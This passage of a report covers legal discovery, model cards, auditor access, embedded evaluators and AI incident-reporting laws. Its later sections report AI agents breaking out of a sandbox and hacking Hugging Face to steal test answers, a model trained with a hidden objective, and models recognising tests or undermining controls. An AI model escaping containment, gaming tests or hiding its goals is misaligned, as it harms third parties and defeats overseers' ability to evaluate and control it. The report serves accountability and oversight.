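The court has not yet decided who is right. In June 2026 it let the claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 9 March 2027 the court will consider whether the applicants may sue as a group.

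### Discovery in Europe

Most of continental Europe has no general discovery. A claimant normally has to bring her own evidence, and to get a document from the other side, she must identify it fairly precisely and explain why it matters. That is hard for someone who doesn't know what records the company keeps. However, French judges can order steps to secure evidence before a lawsuit starts if the claimant has a legitimate reason, and EU law provides for disclosure orders in some kinds of claim. England and Ireland are closer to the American model, and English courts can require a party to disclose documents that damage its own case.

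This difference makes access requests more valuable in Europe. The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam used data-protection law to get facts that American drivers would have sought through discovery. Europeans can sometimes use the American system too. Under Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code, someone involved in a foreign lawsuit can ask an American court to order a person or company in its district to hand over evidence. The court may refuse, and the claimant needs an American lawyer, but many of the largest AI companies could be subject to such an order.

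### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using millions of its articles to build their AI systems. The newspaper could test ChatGPT, and it attached examples of copied text to its complaint. But it couldn't learn from its own prompts how often ordinary users received its articles. OpenAI publicly called such copying "a rare bug", and only the company's logs could show whether that was true.

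In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve its ChatGPT logs, including conversations that users had deleted. She ended the blanket order in October. Particle.news' *Judge Ends Broad ChatGPT Log Retention, Keeps Targeted Exceptions in NYT Case* reports that OpenAI could delete chats created after 26 September, except those from accounts or domains that the Times had flagged. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

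The Times and the other news organisations that had joined the case asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. It then resisted handing over those 20 million in full, citing its users' privacy, but Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, according to the law firm Anderson Kill's commentary *Special Edition* (2025).

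The smaller sample is less precise but would still show whether the copying was rare. Suppose one conversation in a million reproduces a news article. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 such conversations, and one of 120 million about 120. If a sample contains *k* examples, chance alone makes the estimated rate uncertain by roughly 1/√*k*, or about 22% for the smaller sample and 9% for the larger. A larger sample would not correct for bias, however. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats, an estimate based on the surviving conversations would be too low, no matter how many were sampled.

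The privacy objection is serious because these users have nothing to do with the lawsuit, and many told ChatGPT things they wouldn't tell a friend. To protect them, Wang relied on the reduced number of conversations, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts who can see the conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) notes that OpenAI had failed to explain how the sample endangered privacy despite the protective order.

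Removing names is the weakest of these protections, because someone who pastes in her CV or describes her divorce may still be recognisable. If OpenAI had searched the sample itself and handed over only the matches, it would have exposed far fewer strangers, but the newspapers could not have checked what the search missed, such as an article that ChatGPT had lightly reworded. Wang's solution seems reasonable for a limited sample that only lawyers and experts can read. The earlier order to keep everyone's deleted chats is harder to defend, since the court later managed with a much narrower one.

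In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The earlier logs matter because conversations from after the filter can't show how often ChatGPT copied articles without it.

### What OpenAI could search

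The newspapers also wanted to know which of their articles were in OpenAI's training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. The court therefore had OpenAI set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the newspapers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops.

The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the Times and its fellow claimants call themselves, now argue that OpenAI could search both its training data and its logs all along. They cite the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI representative whom the court ordered to sit for a second deposition because he was badly prepared for the first. He testified in April 2026, about six weeks after the main period for gathering evidence ended. The newspapers say that reaching that point took at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement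 conferences.

They also accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and of continuing to delete some after Wang's preservation order. On 9 July 2026 they asked the court to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations in its defence, to find that OpenAI's logs would have shown substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. They asked for their legal costs as well.

These are one side's allegations, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the request for sanctions yet. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Outsiders can't weigh the central evidence because the public copy of the newspapers' brief blacks out what Monaco said about the searches. Although the lawyers have learned a great deal about how OpenAI handled the newspapers' articles, the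 public still doesn't know after nearly three years how often ChatGPT copied them.

### The crash data on Tesla's servers

A federal judge in Florida had already considered a similar accusation. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

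The family and Angulo needed to know what the car had detected before the crash. After a collision, a Tesla packages this information into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company, which spreads the files across its servers and indexes them. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the claimants first asked for crash data in May 2023. Tesla produced some video and logs, but said it had searched its index and found no snapshot.

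In 2024 the claimants got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the claimants' lawyers then hired a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit. The hacker objected because starting it could overwrite the data, and he worked from a copy instead. He found the snapshot within minutes. The car had marked it for deletion after receiving confirmation that Tesla had its own copy. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

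The hacker turned the data into a video of what the car had detected. The car registered a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through where the couple stood. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The claimants said other data showed the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds, and argued that the car should have warned McGee. Tesla used the same video to argue that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

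The claimants asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour as a sanction, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused because she found too little evidence that Tesla had hidden the data deliberately, and because the claimants had the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the cost of recovering and testing the data. Awkwardly, the claimants' success in finding the evidence themselves counted against a heavier penalty, because it reduced the harm that Tesla's failure to produce it did to their case.

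In a separate crash lawsuit, another Florida judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders from two years earlier to hand over evidence, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Electrek reports that four days before the sanctions hearing, Tesla produced about 123,000 pages, which the judge called "virtually useless".

In August 2025 the jury in the Benavides case found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. It is hard to say how much the snapshot contributed, because jurors saw the video but also heard how long Tesla had failed to produce the data. Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably affected the verdict significantly. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal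 Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Business groups and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) support Tesla's pending appeal.

Another family might not be able to repeat this. The hacker says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

### Who gets to read the evidence

Bloom first issued her sanctions order under seal, so the public could not read it. In American courts, documents that the parties exchange in discovery are not usually public. Once someone files them with the court, the public generally has a right to see them, and a party that wants them sealed must give good reasons.

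OpenAI tried to meet that test in the lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The public already knew that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, that she had opened another, and that nobody at the company had told the police about the first. The magazine Mother Jones had also published parts of her conversations this autumn. The public did not have the full record, which would show what she asked, how ChatGPT replied and what came before the published passages.

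On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the logs secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out her answers to OpenAI's arguments:

| OpenAI's reason for secrecy | Why Corley rejected it |
|---|---|
| British Columbia's privacy law | The reference was vague, and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month |
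| The Canadian police investigation | The police had not asked for secrecy |
| The US Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications | OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT |

The province opposed secrecy. Corley also thought a blanket request was particularly inappropriate given how much the press had already published.

She allowed some redactions, which the claimants themselves had requested. Tactical advice and instructions for making explosives or other weapons will stay out of the public version for now, and the two sides have 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal for sealing them. This exception is sensible because such material could help an imitator, and readers can understand what went wrong without it. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's response to someone who said she was a troubled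 minor is a central issue in the lawsuits. The rest is due for release on 8 December.

Privacy rightly counted for much less in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits than in the New York Times case. The Tumbler Ridge dispute is about one dead user's conversations, whereas the newspapers wanted millions of strangers' conversations to measure how often something happened.

### When relatives ask for a dead user's logs

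A parent may find a dead child's conversations on an unlocked phone. Otherwise, the family depends on the company to provide them. The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, although EU countries can make their own rules for it.

Most American states have adopted versions of a model law, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under it, an executor can generally get the contents of a dead person's emails and messages only if the person had agreed to this or a court orders it. The executor can usually get access to other digital property unless the person had forbidden it. A conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit either category neatly, since the user isn't talking to another person. If the user left no instructions, the executor would generally need a court order if the conversation counts as a communication, but usually not if it counts as other property. Corley's finding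 on the Stored Communications Act weakens one argument that a company might use to refuse a family's request, but it doesn't settle which category applies.

Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in Connecticut in 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company declined to provide the full history of those chats. The estate had to rely largely on videos of them that her son had posted online.

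A living user's family can also lack a full record of what a chatbot said. One lawsuit over Google's chatbot Gemini concerns a 13-year-old girl and rests on her school's records of what she did on her Chromebook. Bot Mutiny notes that those records contain Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. That may be enough to start a case, but a court would want to read the rest of the replies before deciding what Gemini had told her.

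### What the company knew

A family with complete logs would still learn only what the chatbot wrote. To show that the company was careless, the family usually also needs evidence of what its staff knew and when.

Court-ordered disclosure will matter in a group of San Francisco lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. They say OpenAI designed it to please users and rushed it to market without enough safety testing. *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026) reports lawyer Harshita Ganesh's prediction that the main fight will be over discovery. She expects the claimants to ask for internal safety evaluations,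 records of attempts to make the model misbehave, and messages about product plans.

Courts may have to settle several legal questions first. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and traditional product-liability law covers products. AI companies are also expected to invoke the constitutional right to free speech and Section 230, the law that protected the platforms in Stewart's study. If a judge accepted one of these defences at the outset, a family could lose before seeing any internal documents.

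Ganesh thinks that companies with well-documented safety tests will be better placed in court. That is probably true of a company that acted on its tests, but if a company found a danger and launched anyway, its records would be the claimants' best evidence. Fear of discovery can therefore encourage staff to test less or to discuss problems by phone rather than in writing. A legal duty to record tests would reduce this temptation, because failing to keep a record would itself be a violation.

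### Time, money and silence

Discovery has forced out information that companies had refused to give or said they did not have, but it has usually taken years.

| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | Crash, April 2019 | Claimants recover the snapshot, October 2024 | 5 years 6 months |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Lawsuit, December 2023 | Order to produce 20 million conversations, November 2025 | 1 year 11 months |
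| Mobley v. Workday | Lawsuit, February 2023 | Hearing on whether applicants can sue as a group, March 2027 | 4 years 1 month |
| Tumbler Ridge | Shooting, February 2026 | Planned release of logs, December 2026 | 10 months |

The AI Act will require companies to keep logs for six months, which is shorter than all of these periods. American law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. That rule works after a fatal crash, but a landlord has little reason to expect a lawsuit from an applicant who doesn't know that a system scored her.

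The cost of suing excludes even more people. Suppose Mara lost $6,000 and her lawyer would receive a third of whatever she won. An expert who charged $500 an hour would use up the lawyer's $2,000 in four hours. If 15,000 people with the same loss could sue together, the lawyer's share would be $30 million, enough to pay for years of discovery. When losses are small, whether anyone sees the evidence often depends on whether a court lets people sue as a group. A contract that sends disputes to private arbitration can also keep the evidence hidden, because it often rules out group claims and allows much less discovery.

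Plaintiffs who do get the evidence may agree to keep it confidential when they settle. Tesla settled at least four other Autopilot cases before trial. Benavides's sister and Angulo told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know what had happened. A settlement can end discovery even when its terms are public, as in the book authors' case against Anthropic.

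An injured person has good reason to accept a settlement that pays her medical bills, and the company may pay extra for her silence, even though other drivers would benefit from what she knows. Florida has tried to limit such bargains since 1990 with a law that voids agreements that conceal a "public hazard". But someone has to learn that an agreement exists and then challenge it.

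## What can auditors learn from model cards, and what more do they need?

A confidential settlement can hide a product's fault from people who still use it. An auditor might find such a fault before anyone is hurt, but she usually can't compel a developer to hand over documents, so she starts with what it has published. For an AI model, that is mostly the model card.

### What a card contains

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a card, a page or two long, describing who built it, what it is for, how the developer tested it, what data went into training and testing, and where it is likely to fail. They also asked for separate results for different groups of people, because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose a tenant-scoring model makes errors on 2% of applicants in a group that makes up 90%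 of the total, and on 20% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, which looks acceptable. An auditor who saw both groups' figures on the card would know to investigate the errors in the smaller group.

The system cards that leading developers publish in 2026 are far longer. They typically report whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, how easily users can get around its safeguards, and whether it deceives people or behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. An auditor can repeat some of the developer's tests and check whether the results support its conclusions.

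But a card describes a model in general, before or at release. A card for the system that scored Mara might give its error rate for each group without showing whether her own score was wrong. It would not mention the other woman's eviction or the letting agency's choice of 45 as the pass mark. It might also omit the faulty name-matching, which may not be part of the model.

The developer also decides what goes on the card. Busuioc and colleagues distinguish between disclosing original material and *communicating* an account of it, which the organisation under scrutiny controls and no outsider checks. Most of a model card is communication in this sense.

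### What developers leave out

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built their main model, the model itself and its use. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

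The fall is partly due to the index adding companies and new indicators. The scores also measure disclosure, not safety or honesty, so a company could earn a point by publishing a bad test result.

Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 AI agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in early 2026. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents that worked most independently, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. A card for the underlying model can't replace such an evaluation, because an agent's developer also gives it tools and permissions. A model that is harmless in conversation may do damage once it can send emails.

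### Which laws require these documents

Publishing a model card used to be voluntary, but two laws now require developers of large models to provide some of the same information, and a third will from January 2027.

| Law | What developers must provide | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation for the AI Office on request, information for companies that build on the model, and a public summary of training data | In force since August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 |
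| California's SB 53 | A public report when releasing a new frontier model; the largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely similar safety documents, after amendments that brought it close to California's law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's code of practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It includes a standard documentation form, but much of the completed form goes only to regulators or business customers. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models also send the AI Office a detailed report on each one.

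SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the published documents, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could obtain the missing passages during that time.

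These laws, which also require reports of serious incidents, are aimed at general-purpose and frontier models. A small company's tenant-scoring model would normally fall outside all three sets of rules. The AI Act's separate documentation duties for high-risk systems might cover it, but only from December 2027.

### What each level of access allows

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed. Their definition covers access to data, logs and documentation as well as the model. They also report that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, so an auditor with full access may still find little documentation.

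The table shows what different kinds of access could reveal about the system that scored Mara.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What she might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit applications and read the scores | Foreign surnames lower the score |
| Internal workings | Examine the model's calculations and retrain copies of it | The model infers nationality from other details |
| Training and development records | Read the data, code and earlier test results | The training data contained evictions attributed to the wrong people |
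| Staff and internal documents | Interview engineers and read their messages | The company knew about the mistaken identities |

She would also need the deployer's logs to learn how many real applicants the error affected.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than outputs. An auditor who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has to guess which inputs will cause failures. If 3,000 random tests produce no failure, she can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A system that scores a million people could still fail on nearly 1,000 of them.

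An auditor with access to a model's internal calculations can work out which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, and test those changes. She can also retrain a copy to check whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has only learned not to display it. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see development records, which can show what the developer already tested and where it found problems. To limit leaks, they suggested letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's own computers without taking the model away.

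An experiment at Anthropic provides some evidence that auditors need more than the ability to prompt a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only prompt the model, and failed. The evidence is limited because only one team lacked the extra access. Since the other three had both the internals and the training data, the result also doesn't show which mattered more.

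It also matters when auditors get access. The safety-testing organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) against testing only the finished model shortly before release. By then, a company may already have used the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo points to this year's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it wants to be the embedded evaluator, but the point about timing holds whoever does the testing.

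### When the employer decides whether the law applies

Better access doesn't help auditors if a company can decide that it doesn't need an audit. Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use an automated hiring tool must commission an independent bias audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If it selects 12% of women and 20% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

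The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer that believes its recruiters are in charge of hiring decisions can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone why.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer publishes nothing whether it uses no such tool, thinks its tool isn't covered, or ignores its duty.

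In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in about two years, which is not surprising because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

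The city could fix much of this by making employers file a short statement listing the tools they use and explaining why they think any are exempt. An official could then check the reasoning, and a false statement would itself be evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Leading AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders work in their offices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had previously worked mostly from documents and limited model access. In the spring, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of AI automating AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published an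 updated review that took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

METR's access at Anthropic then grew. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work there between August and October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that these employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment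 teams.

Anthropic's August risk report shows why auditors may need more than the public version. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

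The public sentence was technically consistent with that number, but a reader would be unlikely to guess how close it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI took a narrower approach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot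 with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and states that the access is not "employee-like". METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

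### Who chooses, who publishes and who redacts

The terms differ in ways that affect how much an outsider can learn from the results. The top row of the table shows the conditions for another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), completed under an older agreement.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish | What the company can remove |
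|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, older terms at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | A review, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Any part, though it removed nothing |
| METR, new terms at Anthropic | Broad internal access | Its findings, with no veto | Sensitive material in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Two reports; remarks by staff only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can prove them independently | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
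| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

The most troubling of these limits is that Transluce will report publicly only on released models. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public won't learn the results, even though Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI.

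Researchers also criticise the limits on evaluators' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem able to interview staff. She said interviews "help you find your blind spots". If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter someone who wants to report a problem. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

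Even when auditors have broad access, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Their agreement let them disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence that were missing.

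Developers have real reasons for such limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Publishing a technique that speeds up research would also speed up competitors' work. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give it the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

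Critics answer that an evaluator's word is a poor substitute for evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice because accountants broadly agree on how to audit. Two capable AI evaluators could read the same internal data and reach different conclusions, so other researchers need to see the data to judge who is right.

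*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it evaluates, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic likens the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges's conclusion goes too far, since METR's criticism of the February report led to an expected revision of the text. But METR can provide that check only if Anthropic continues to invite it.

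The arguments for secrecy are strong reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons to withhold the full evidence from a public authority that can keep it confidential. A rule like the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would let someone other than the developer judge each redaction.

### A pledge to use outside auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but argues that the assessment programme still falls short of Altman's promise. Without agreed standards for these evaluations, each company can largely decide for itself what counts as keeping the pledge.

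METR and Transluce accept no payment for their work inside the companies, which protects their independence but limits how many people they can send. A commercial firm could send a hundred people, but it would depend on the company for its fee. Regulators could avoid both problems by funding auditors through a levy on developers and deciding which auditors to assign. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

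## How does anyone learn of AI failures they did not witness?

Auditors examine only some systems, and people usually ask for their data only if they suspect that something went wrong. Mara knew that she had lost the flat, but if a landlord's software leaves someone off a shortlist, they might not even know that they were rejected. Two kinds of duty help people who don't know enough to ask: telling them that an organisation used an AI system on them, and reporting failures to an authority.

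### Telling people that a system was used

Mara would have known whom to ask if her refusal letter had included one sentence naming the scoring system and the company behind it. The GDPR comes close to requiring this. Organisations that make fully automated decisions with serious effects must tell people, unprompted, that they do so. But they can usually do this in the privacy notice they provide when they collect the data, and few applicants read that notice.

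The AI Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under Article 50, people must generally be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. The separate duty to tell people about high-risk systems used in decisions about them starts only in December 2027. If a chatbot took Mara's application and a scoring system rejected it, the Act would now require disclosure of the chatbot but not of the scoring system.

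California will go further in January 2027, when its privacy regulations start requiring many businesses to give notice before they use software to replace human judgement in decisions about housing, jobs or loans. Software counts as replacing human judgement unless a human reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision, so a clerk who spends four seconds on a file would probably not meet the standard.

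But someone who receives a notice of this kind learns only that a system was used. If the same name-matching error led to 4,000 refusals, every applicant would get much the same letter and none could see the pattern. The software company or a regulator could see it if somebody reported the error.

### What companies have to report

Two EU duties and two American state laws now set out when AI companies must report failures.

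| Duty | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authorities | No general right to see reports |
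| AI Act, Article 55: the most powerful general-purpose models | The same definition; the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for most serious harm | The EU's AI Office | No general right to see reports |
| California's SB 53 | Theft of a model or loss of control over it, if someone is hurt; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, any suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary |
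| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |

Article 73 has the same problem as the right to an explanation in Article 86. It has formally applied since August 2026, but a provider could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The EU did postpone the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident, so the letting agency might never tell the software company about Mara.

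Article 55 (for new models) and SB 53 already apply, and the RAISE Act will apply from January. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

The federal government opposes much of this state legislation but has not overridden it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Such an order can lead to lawsuits, but only Congress or a court can set a state law aside. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If federal rules are adopted, California's SB 53, as published on CounselStack, lets the state accept reports made under them, provided they are at least as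 strict as its own.

All four duties are owed to authorities, and none requires a company to tell the people it harmed. The GDPR already requires companies to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk. A similar rule for AI incidents would help Mara more than any report to a regulator, since the software company could write to everyone whose record it had mismatched.

### An attack below the threshold

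A serious failure tested these laws in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its models could hack. It confined them to a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

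A state official told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if two further conditions hold:

- the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it; and
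- it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI had designed a test of hacking, not of escape, so the first condition was arguably met. It is much harder to say whether the agents deceived anyone or whether the attack made a catastrophe more likely. Often nobody can answer those questions without an investigation, so they are a poor basis for a rule about when to alert investigators.

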